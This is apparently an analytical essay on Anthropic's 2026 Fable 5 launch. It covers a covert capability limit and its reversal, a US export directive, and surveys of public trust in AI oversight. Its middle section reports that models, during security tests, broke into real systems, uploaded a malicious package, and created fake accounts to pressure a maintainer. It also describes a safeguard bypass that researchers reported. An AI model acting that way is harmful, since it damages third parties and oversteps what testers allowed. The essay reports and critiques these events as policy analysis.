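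In some kinds of work, the rate can also be much higher than the average of under 5%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a document of test results and safety disclosures, reports that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical coding tasks. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8, so public users lost about 70% of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8 on this test. On SWE-bench Pro, another coding test, Fable 5 scored only 0.3 points below Mythos 5.

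The launch post left out a fourth limit, which Anthropic disclosed on page 13 of the 319-page system card. This hidden limit covered the development of frontier language models, such as building the systems for a model's first stage of training, spreading training across many machines, and designing chips for machine learning. Some accounts say the limit targeted distillation, but the original passage lists distillation among the limits that users would be told about. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* and Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) both quote the original passage, which Anthropic has since rewritten.

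The two are easy to confuse because both can protect Anthropic from rivals, and one section of the system card calls the hidden limit "competitive use safeguards". *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the hidden limit as a switch to a less capable model, which is another common mistake. Under the original policy, the user stayed on Fable 5, but Anthropic made the model less effective. It could do this by altering the text the model received, adjusting its internal activity as it worked, or retraining a small number of parameters.

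Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The burden on those organisations could still have been heavy. If they used Fable 5 as much as the average organisation did, the limit would have affected at least 30% of their requests (0.03% divided by 0.1%). The true share was probably lower, since companies that train AI models tend to be heavy users. Nobody outside Anthropic could check the estimate, because the people affected had no way of knowing that they were.

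Anthropic gave three reasons for limiting this work. In the system card, it worried about speeding up other developers whose models might pose similar risks without comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe the danger was. It added that its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models. After the criticism began, a spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the United States and its allies led in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that Anthropic did not want Claude to help adversaries catch up. All three reasons can be sincere, but they justify different limits. A careless American company would raise the concern about safeguards but not the one about adversaries, and the ban on competing models would apply to even a careful rival.

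On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic announced that it would make the limit visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, like those about cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic kept the restriction, and a version still applies to the company's newer models.

### Why the hidden limit drew more anger

The visible limits affected far more people than the hidden one, yet critics found them easier to accept. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the researcher Nathan Lambert called the cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating but within Anthropic's rights and consistent with its stated views. He objected to a model that became less intelligent without notice, and asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier for AI research too. When Anthropic adopted one, he credited it for changing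 quickly but wrote that this did not fully repair the broken trust.

Willison similarly accepted Glasswing in April but objected in June to a model that "silently corrupts its replies". Two people are a tiny sample, but their reactions show that someone can accept a severe restriction and still reject a much smaller one that is hidden. Willison also objected to the restriction itself, writing in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) that it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely.

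Users cannot work around a limit they do not know about. Someone who gets a deliberately weakened answer may blame her own idea or build on the answer's mistakes. Academics who test models had a particular reason to worry, since they might publish scores for a weakened Fable 5 as if it were working normally. Doubt also spread beyond the affected 0.03% of traffic, because any user who got a disappointing answer could wonder whether Anthropic had weakened it.

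The choice of subject made matters worse because Anthropic competes with people who build language models, but not with people who write computer viruses. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and wrote that it strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". His point was partly about other people's restrictions. If the public comes to see one safety restriction as a commercial trick, it may trust the next one less, even if that one really is meant for safety.

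Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for frontier AI research while restricting others. The system card partly supports this, since it describes extensive internal use of Mythos 5, including by Anthropic's researchers. Howard proposed the reverse arrangement, in which the leading developer would not use its top model for frontier AI work but everyone else could. He thought this would stop the frontier from advancing, but the second-placed developer could use the model to overtake the first. His proposal also wouldn't address Anthropic's worry that other developers lacked safeguards. But it does show how unequal the original rule was, because Anthropic restricted other developers' research without accepting any limit on its own.

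Stratechery instead argues that Anthropic sincerely believes it is the only company worried enough about superintelligence, and that this belief makes every policy that is good for its business feel justified. The hidden limit is some evidence that Anthropic was willing to hold rivals back in secret. It is weaker evidence for Stratechery's further claim that Anthropic thinks nobody else should build frontier models, because Anthropic's stated concern was about developers without adequate safeguards.

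### What visibility costs

Anthropic gave practical reasons for the secrecy. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to spend time making one robust. It can target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly "with very few false positives".

Suppose each rewording of a forbidden request has a 10% chance of getting past a visible block. If the attempts are independent, someone who tries 20 versions has about an 88% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰), and will know immediately because no notice appears. With a hidden limit, they would get 20 answers, about two of them at full strength, and would have to test them all to find out which. To cut their overall chance with the visible block to about 18%, the developer has to reduce the chance per attempt to 1%, which usually means also blocking many innocent requests that resemble the forbidden ones.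 These numbers are invented, but *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the same method. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets just past the edge of the block still hasn't reached anything dangerous.

The researchers who demanded a visible limit were probably asking for one that would stop them more often, as Anthropic's spokesperson warned when announcing the change. The change was still worthwhile for most of them, because a false positive does less damage when the user can see it. Comparing the two limits only by their number of false positives therefore understates the harm done by the hidden one.

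Secrecy would also have worked best against the wrong people, because a large company training its own model can compare Fable 5's suggestions with those of other models and measure which work, while a doctoral student with a small budget often can't. Anthropic could instead have delayed Fable 5 until it had a good enough visible classifier. Since it could promise one within a day of the launch, the delay might have been short, although the first version may have been crude.

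### The export-control directive

The government took its most drastic step two days after the reversal. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone, although the order did not require a general shutdown. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the order as an escalation in the use of export controls.

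The government feared that hostile users could get past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had reported a way to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The fear was reasonable because Fable 5 had the same weights as Mythos 5, so a complete bypass would have given the public the abilities that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release in April. Anthropic had warned that someone would probably find such a bypass eventually. Amazon was also unlikely to have made the report maliciously, since it had invested in Anthropic and supplied much of its computing power.

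Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and revealed nothing special. When it repeated the tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the one demonstration, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5. It also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. These findings suggest that the government overestimated the danger from this bypass, but both come from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in getting its product back on sale. The letter Anthropic received gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders could not compare the two sides' evidence.

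Even if the danger was serious, nationality was a poor criterion. An American criminal could have used the same bypass, and the person best able to fix it might have been a foreign engineer at Anthropic. The process was also weak. By Anthropic's account, the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, yet the order came three days after the launch and took effect immediately. Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". That standard is fair, but Anthropic's own hidden limit of three days earlier would not have met its requirement of transparency.

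Some people suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after it refused to allow its models to be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also relays a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) notes that the government asked OpenAI to confine GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in the same month. That makes it less likely that the policy was aimed only at Anthropic, although Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

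On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms in routine coding. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing, and a significant amount of computing power. According to 9to5Mac, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed an export licence after agreeing to look for security risks, work with officials on future releases and report malicious activity.

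The public got a somewhat stricter model, and the government gained influence over later ones. Bove notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public and could hardly risk the government switching off its products at any time. Its agreement to the new terms is therefore weak evidence that it thought them fair. Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would rate how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily an attacker can use it, and how easily others could find it. If the scale had existed in June, the two sides could at least have argued about the same question.

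### How the restrictions compare

| Restriction | Stated purpose | Who decided | Criteria | Notice to those affected | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Fix flaws before attackers find them | Anthropic | Builds or maintains critical software | Public announcement | Application tiers replaced it in October |
| Objection to wider Mythos access | Security and computing capacity, according to unnamed officials | White House | None published | Press reports | Continuing talks with Anthropic |
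| Open limits on Fable 5 | Prevent cyberattacks, biological weapons and distillation | Anthropic | Topics named, exact boundaries secret | Each time | Anthropic promised to narrow them |
| Hidden limit on Fable 5 | Avoid speeding up less careful developers | Anthropic | Three examples of forbidden work | None when it took effect | Anthropic agreed to make it visible after a day |
| Export-control directive | Stop hostile users who bypass safeguards | US government | Nationality | None in advance | The government lifted it after 18 days |

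The open limits on Fable 5 come closest of the five to meeting the conditions for a legitimate restriction, because users knew what Anthropic was restricting and when. However, the limits were too broad. Glasswing had a clear purpose but vague criteria. Anthropic improved on this in October, when it replaced the programme with three levels of access that security teams can apply for and moved the existing members into one of them. The hidden limit and the White House's objection gave the people affected the least chance to respond. The directive had the clearest criterion, but it still excluded the wrong people.

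A government can claim a public mandate that Anthropic lacks, but in this case the government acted without publishing its reasons. Anthropic published more, partly to persuade customers, and it corrected its worst mistake in less time than the government took to lift the directive.

### Whether computing power was the real reason

A shortage of computing power is a rival explanation for the restrictions. If Anthropic could not serve everyone, safety would have been a more flattering reason to give for keeping Mythos from the public. The White House reportedly doubted Anthropic's capacity in April, and the terms of Fable 5's launch show that the company did face limits. Anthropic included the model in subscriptions only until 22 June, after which subscribers would have to pay for it separately, and promised to restore it to those plans when it had enough capacity. When Fable 5 returned in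 July, subscribers could spend only half their weekly allowance on it. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 also cost twice as much as the company's Opus models.

A shortage of computing power could therefore have contributed to the April restriction, despite Anthropic's denial. But it can't explain why Anthropic kept restricting Mythos 5 after 9 June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same weights and the same price, so a new Mythos customer should have needed about as much computing power as a new Fable customer. Yet Anthropic accepted any number of Fable customers and very few Mythos customers. The difference between the products was the safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports the same division in September, when Fable 5.1 became generally available and Mythos 5.1 stayed with vetted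 partners.

Anthropic also said openly when a limit was due to a lack of capacity. A company that wanted to disguise a shortage as caution would have had little reason to do that.

### Whether the danger was real

Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, mocked Anthropic for calling the model too dangerous in April and selling it to anyone in June. The change was less abrupt than he suggests. Anthropic had written in April that it hoped to offer models of this class widely once safeguards could block their most dangerous outputs, and Fable 5 had such safeguards. A better question is whether the abilities those safeguards restricted were dangerous.

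The system card's strongest evidence in biology came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using AI and had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from an engineered disease. With help from Mythos 5, two of the three non-specialist teams outperformed all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. This is the levelling effect that supporters of the equalizer argument hope for, in a field where it could also help people build weapons. The exercise involved only six teams and did not require them to attempt the laboratory work. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for helping to create new biological weapons, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models.

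The evidence on computer security is stronger. In July Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK that effectively halved its key strength. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that would withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

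The discovery confirms that Mythos Preview could find a weakness that experts had missed. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack endangered no one and probably spared future users a weak standard. Limiting access to the model may have kept other researchers from finding more such weaknesses.

Later incidents showed a danger that restricting outsiders does not address. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt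 to hide what they had done.

In a separate incident in July at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and the cybersecurity safeguards off. It reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. It also replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

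These cases support Anthropic's view that the unrestricted model was dangerous. But the people running the tests were the kind of trusted insiders who get access under a gated release, and no classifier applied to public users would have stopped them. The problem is not unique to Mythos, since Meta and Google have confirmed that their own models entered real companies' systems during tests. Restricting access reduces the number of people who might misuse a model on purpose, but it does much less to prevent accidents, which depend on how carefully the people with access work.

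This evidence can't show how many attacks the restrictions prevented, but it makes it very hard to sustain the claim that Anthropic invented the danger for publicity. The hidden limit rested on a different worry, about faster AI development. When Anthropic imposed it, the system card reported no sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI progress that could be attributed to AI. By autumn, METR's figures suggested that the pace of Anthropic's research had nearly doubled. That makes the worry more credible than it looked in June, but it doesn't make the secrecy any more defensible.

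### How far the online reaction can be trusted

Nearly all the evidence about how people reacted to the hidden limit comes from posts that journalists and bloggers chose to quote. Willison wrote of "widespread outrage from the research community", and Goldman described a sharp response from a wide range of people in AI. Neither counted posts or explained how they sampled them. There seems to be no systematic study of the posts about this episode, so nobody can say what share were hostile, how many came from a few very active accounts, or whether people outside AI noticed.

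The people quoted were also unusually likely to care about the limit, because it applied to people who develop language models. Such developers write about AI in public far more than most users do. Lambert builds open models, and Howard runs a research group. Their complaints may be right, but these critics do not represent the hundreds of millions of people to whom Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5. Goldman included two more favourable comments, but these praised the model and did not defend the hidden limit. One was from Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before.

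A proper study would collect every post that matched fixed search terms over a fixed period, remove duplicates and automated accounts, and have several people classify a random sample without seeing who wrote each post. It would also need to separate complaints about secrecy from complaints about the restriction itself, since many posts mixed the two. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, joked about a model that refuses to help with cancer and becomes "a bit dumb" about the AI side of Alzheimer's research. The refusal is an open limit and the drop in ability is the hidden one, so counting angry words would not show which of them caused the anger.

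The posts show which objections informed critics raised, but they are weaker evidence of how many people shared them. They also show that people who disagreed about Glasswing or about open models could agree that a model should not secretly underperform. The criticism very likely caused the reversal, since Anthropic changed its policy within about a day and apologised to the people complaining. Finding out whether the distrust extended beyond them requires asking people who did not choose to post, as pollsters did that same June.

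## What surveys show about distrust and support for oversight

Suspicion of AI companies' motives extends well beyond the researchers who complained about Fable 5. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which polled 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June, 43% thought the regulations AI companies propose mainly benefit the companies, by favouring established firms and blocking competition. Only 9% thought the proposals were mainly meant to protect the public, 15% thought both motives counted equally, and 33% were unsure.

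The poll that found this much suspicion of capture found very little opposition to safety rules, so suspecting capture does not seem to turn people against them. For the most powerful AI systems, 89% wanted independent evaluators to review them before release, 89% wanted companies to publish their safety test results, and 81% said the federal government should be able to block a system found to pose a risk. The parties hardly differed. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 91% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans supported independent review, and that 83% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans supported the power to block.

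### How many suspicious people must support the rules

Verasight's published tables break the answers down by age, but not by whether people suspected the companies. The totals still give a minimum for how many people suspected the companies and supported oversight anyway. In the sample, 43% thought the proposals mainly benefit the companies, and about 12% opposed independent review. Even if all of those opponents were among the 43%, that would leave 31% of the sample, or about 72% of the suspicious group, who supported review. For the power to block a release, which 19% opposed, the minimum is 24% of the sample, or about 56% of the suspicious group.

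The same calculation works for adults under 30, who were the most suspicious age group.

| Group and rule | Suspecters | Opponents of the rule | Fewest suspecters who support it | As a share of suspecters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults, independent review | 43% | 12% | 31 points | 72% |
| All adults, power to block | 43% | 19% | 24 points | 56% |
| Under-30s, independent review | 53% | 16% | 37 points | 70% |
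| Under-30s, power to block | 53% | 20% | 33 points | 62% |

The true shares are probably higher, since some opponents of the rules must have trusted the companies or been unsure about them. If people suspicious of the companies opposed the rules as often as everyone else, 88% of them would support review and 81% would support the power to block.

The survey's margin of error is 2.8 points, which matters more for the power to block than for independent review. If the true share of suspecters were 2.8 points lower and the true share of opponents 2.8 points higher, at least 63% of suspecters would still support review, but the minimum for the power to block would fall to 46%. We can therefore safely conclude that most suspecters support independent review, and that most probably support the power to block. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports support for that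 power as 80% instead of 81%, which alone would lower the minimum from 56% to about 54%.

The calculation doesn't rule out that suspicion reduces support. In the extreme case, 72% of suspecters and 100% of the rest of the country would support review, a gap of 28 points. The calculation also doesn't establish how strongly suspecters support review. About 53% of the sample strongly supported independent review. Every suspecter could be in the remaining 47%, so it is possible, though unlikely, that none of them strongly supported it.

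### What the questions left out

The policy questions had no "not sure" option, so people with no opinion had to choose a side or skip the question. A poll from the week before, reported in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), suggests how much this could affect the results. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. It advocates government oversight of AI, although it describes its polling as independent. When it asked about mandatory safety testing before release and let people say they were unsure, 71% were in favour and 13% against. Opposition was about the same as in Verasight's question on independent review, but support was 18 points lower.

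That comparison is rough because the two polls used different samples and wording. But if the lower figure is closer to the truth, 29% of adults do not actively support review. If all of them are suspecters, then only 14 of the 43 percentage points, or about a third of suspecters, would have to support it. The high minimum for review therefore depends partly on counting people who leaned towards a rule only when pressed. People who are unsure have not turned against safety rules, and few people in either poll opposed them outright.

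The order of the questions may also have raised support. Verasight asked about the policies first, so people gave their views on review before reading that companies might want regulation to block competition. Asking about motives first might have made some of them warier, but it would have measured how people react to a reminder. The order Verasight used probably comes closer to what they think without one. A pollster could test whether the order matters by giving each version to a random half of the sample.

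The poll also doesn't show how much the rules matter to respondents. Nobody had to rank independent review against jobs or the cost of living, or say whether it would change their vote. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, but voters can expect that without caring much about the issue themselves.

Verasight also did not tell respondents who had proposed the rules. Someone who distrusts whatever OpenAI proposes could want independent review for that very reason. Review and disclosure mostly burden developers. Of the three rules, only the power to block would directly keep a model from the public, and Verasight did not ask about gated releases, identity checks or refusals. Its results are therefore much better evidence of views on oversight of AI companies than of views on the safety restrictions companies impose on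 users.

The AI Policy Institute asked likely voters more directly who should be in charge. They preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, and required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. The question about review came about a week after President Trump's executive order had made it voluntary. These answers fit the idea that people who distrust companies want someone else to check them.

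An advocacy group can influence its results by choosing which questions to ask, even if it reports the answers honestly. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across the institute's eight versions of the question. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, 57% of voters preferred to ban data centres from their area, but only 38% did when the alternative was a data centre with safety rules. The general finding does not depend on the institute, though. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in September that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

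### When people have to choose between proposals

People can say they support safety, innovation and low prices all at once, because a simple poll question does not make them choose between these goals. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used a conjoint experiment to make people choose between invented proposals. In December 2025, 14,239 adults in seven countries each judged nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. This random variation let Lundgren and Tallberg estimate how much each feature changed people's choices.

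Safety had by far the largest effect. People chose proposals aimed at safety about 12.5 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. They chose proposals that technology firms would develop only 2.9 points less often than those that governments would develop.

The second figure is the closest thing in the study to a test of whether industry involvement reduces support for a safety rule. The effects are roughly additive, so combining them predicts how often people would choose a particular kind of rule. They would choose a national safety rule developed by technology firms about 53% of the time, and a national innovation rule developed by the government about 44% of the time. On average, people cared much more about what a rule was for than about whether industry would develop it.

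But the experiment did not prompt people to consider capture, because it named no company and did not suggest that firms might use the rule against competitors. The introduction also described the industry option as self-regulation, so people were judging who would be in charge as well as who would write the rule. Some may have thought of the industry's technical skill and others of its self-interest, and those reactions could have partly cancelled out.

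The averages also hide large differences between countries. In this table, a positive number in the last column means people preferred government, and a negative one means they preferred technology firms.

| Country | Safety over innovation (points) | Government over technology firms (points) |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* |
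| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 |

\* Could be due to chance.

Brazilians slightly preferred rules from technology firms, and South Africans and Indians had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people are more open to private authority where the state seems less able to govern a complex technology. If so, an American company's endorsement of a rule might reduce support for it in Germany and increase support in Brazil. The preference for safety was also weak in India, though the Indian estimates are unusually uncertain. The Indian sample included few people with little education, so some of their answers were weighted about 17 times as heavily as the average answer. Without that weighting, Indians clearly preferred both safety and government rules.

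Preferences also varied by type of use. People clearly preferred government to technology firms for setting rules on AI in policing and war, but not on AI at work. The topics did not include limits on chatbots, so it is hard to tell which of these results would apply to them.

Survey evidence suggests that ordinary people want AI rules that put safety first more than the elite does, although critics who call safety restrictions gatekeeping often portray safety as an elite concern. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who had a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with people who had none of the three. The elite group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, while its preference for government over technology firms was 8.6 points stronger.

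That finding calls for some caution because Lundgren and Tallberg did not plan the comparison in advance and describe no adjustment for country. In their samples, 48% of Indians and 35% of Chinese respondents had a high income, compared with 13% of Americans, so the elite group may have included many people from India and China. These two countries had the weakest preference for safety, and one of them also had the strongest preference for government. Part of the gap could therefore reflect where people live. The elite in this study also consists of well-paid professionals in general, few of whom have any say over who may use a frontier model.

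### Distrust of companies and distrust of government

People who suspect regulatory capture usually think that companies want to bend the rules and that the government will let them. Distrusting companies may increase their support for regulation, while distrusting the government may reduce it by making them doubt that rules will help.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,099 US adults in mid-2023. The survey measured support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced forms of AI, such as systems smarter than humans. Respondents who trusted AI companies more tended to support both measures less. Each additional standard deviation of trust went with 0.27 standard deviations less support for slowing AI and 0.11 less for bans. Trust in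 government had the opposite association, with 0.23 standard deviations more support for slowing AI and 0.20 more for bans.

If a person were one standard deviation below average in trust of both companies and government, and average in everything else, her distrust of companies would predict 0.27 more support for slowing AI and her distrust of government would predict 0.23 less, a net increase of 0.04. For bans, the two effects would be 0.11 more and 0.20 less, a net drop of 0.09. A person could therefore distrust both companies and government and still support safety rules about as much as the average person does, though the survey cannot show that a change in trust would cause a change in opinion.

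The link with trust in government is less solid than that with trust in companies. In a direct comparison, people who said they trusted governments more were *less* likely to support slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28). The correlation was close to zero on the broader measure that Bullock and colleagues used for their main results. The positive link appeared only when they compared people with the same trust in companies and in AI itself, because people who trust one of these tend to trust all of them. Two of the three questions behind the broader measure also asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which is more about ability than good faith.

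Lundgren and Tallberg, by contrast, found no clear link in their main analysis between support for regulation and trust in either government or technology firms. In an alternative version of the analysis, people with high trust in technology firms were slightly more likely to support regulation, the opposite of the American pattern.

Much of the disagreement is probably due to the surveys asking different questions. Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI "requires regulation". Someone who admires OpenAI can easily agree, especially since OpenAI has called for some regulation itself. The AIMS survey asked about slowing AI development down or banning what OpenAI hopes to build, and an admirer is much less likely to want the government to do that. The two surveys also covered different countries and were more than two years apart. So trust in companies may have little to do with whether people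 want rules, but more to do with how strict they want the rules to be.

Perceived risk from AI predicted support for slowing or banning it better than either kind of trust did. When Bullock and colleagues added perceived risk to their analysis, a one standard deviation increase in it was associated with 0.49 standard deviations more support for slowing AI and 0.59 more for bans. The link between trust in companies and support for slowing AI shrank by about half, and the link with bans disappeared. Some apparent distrust of companies may therefore be fear of their products. Lundgren and Tallberg also found more support for regulation among people who saw AI as a risk. A developer that convinces the public that its model is dangerous may increase support for regulation even among people who doubt its motives.

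People can also want oversight without trusting anyone in particular to provide it. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults for the research organisation RAND. Asked to rate from one to ten how important it was for a responsible body to monitor the most capable AI systems, about 78% chose six or higher, and 48% chose ten. But when asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above".

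Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion. But someone who had considered every option and distrusted them all would also choose it, and the list had no separate "not sure". Among the named options, partnerships were the most popular, either between several countries or between government and business. People who rated monitoring as more important were less inclined to leave it to industry. With each extra point on the importance scale, the odds of choosing private firms over "none of the above" were about 9% lower, and the odds of choosing a multinational partnership were about 23% higher.

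### How trust has changed

Distrust of the government as a regulator of AI has grown slightly overall, with a large rise among Democrats and a smaller fall among Republicans. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* and found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) breaks these figures down by party. The share with little or no confidence rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and people who lean Democratic, and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and people who lean Republican.

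The most likely explanation is that the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys. When asked about AI regulators, many people seem to think of whoever is in power. Their confidence could reverse again after the next election even if the rules stay the same.

Confidence in companies followed the same pattern more weakly. In both years, 59% of adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. That share rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats and fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans.

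Many US adults who have little confidence in the government as an AI regulator still want it to have the power to block a risky release. Verasight and Pew Research Center both aimed to represent all US adults, so their totals can be combined. If 67% have little confidence in the government and 81% want it to have this power, at least 67 + 81 − 100 = 48% of adults hold both views, or about 72% of those with little confidence. The figure is approximate because the two polls were four months apart.

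Someone can think the government is a poor regulator and still think the companies would be worse. When Verasight asked who should generally have the final say in a dispute about AI safety, 49% chose the government and only 15% chose the companies. The poll took place while the export-control directive was keeping Fable 5 offline. Asked whom they trusted more to judge whether that model was safe, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. Although the dispute had dominated discussion among AI researchers, the other 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion.

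Young adults have become more distrustful of how businesses use AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still above the figures for 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, that share fell from 30% to 20% in a year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

Under-30s were also the most suspicious age group in Verasight's poll and the least supportive of independent review, with 84% in favor, compared with 94% of those aged 65 or over. Suspicion could reduce support for safety rules, but young people were also less afraid. Only 34% of them were very concerned that AI could help people develop biological or chemical weapons, compared with 59% of the oldest group. Lower fear could explain the whole ten-point gap, because fear and support are closely linked in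 other surveys. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to compare suspicious and trusting people of the same age who are equally worried about AI.

Demand for government action remained high in the autumn. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported on a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. About eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Yet few thought either party was better at handling AI, and 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling it. About half thought it highly important for the government to promote innovation, and slightly fewer said the same about competing with China.

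None of these trends shows whether suspicion of regulatory capture has grown. Gallup and Pew asked whether companies would use or develop AI responsibly. A person may think a company is careless without thinking it wants to shape the law to hold back its rivals.

### Whether it matters who endorses a rule

The best way to test the gatekeeping charge would be to show people the same safety rule with and without an AI company's endorsement. No published experiment seems to have done this. Rasmussen and Reher's experiment varied who was invited to a hearing rather than who endorsed a rule.

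Verasight ran a similar test with a different kind of sponsor. It asked about a bill that would require AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. A random half of the sample read that Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing politician, had proposed it, and the other half read only that "a Senator" had. According to Verasight, support was 69% without his name and 64% with it. Among Republicans, it was 59% without his name and 48% with it.

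With about 840 people in each half, the overall drop of five points is at the edge of what chance could produce. The name also seems to have made opinions more extreme, since strong support rose from 21% to 24% and strong opposition from 12% to 15%. People evidently used the sponsor as a clue to whether they would like the bill. But people mostly use a politician's name to link a bill to a party, while they could take a company's name as a sign of expertise, self-interest or both. The bill also concerned who should own AI companies, so the result is weak evidence of how support for a safety rule would change.

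In a suitable experiment, each participant would read a short description of either independent review before release or a gated release that limits a model to vetted users. The text would name a leading AI developer, a small competitor, a consumer group or no one as the rule's endorser, chosen at random. Participants would then say whether they supported the rule, with a "not sure" option, and how much it mattered to them. Half of them would answer a question about the endorser's motives before the policy question, and the rest would answer it afterward.

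Such an experiment would have to be large. If 70% of people support a rule with no endorser, researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 65% at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Four endorsement conditions and two rules make eight groups, or about 11,000 people. That is several times the size of an ordinary poll but smaller than Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country study.

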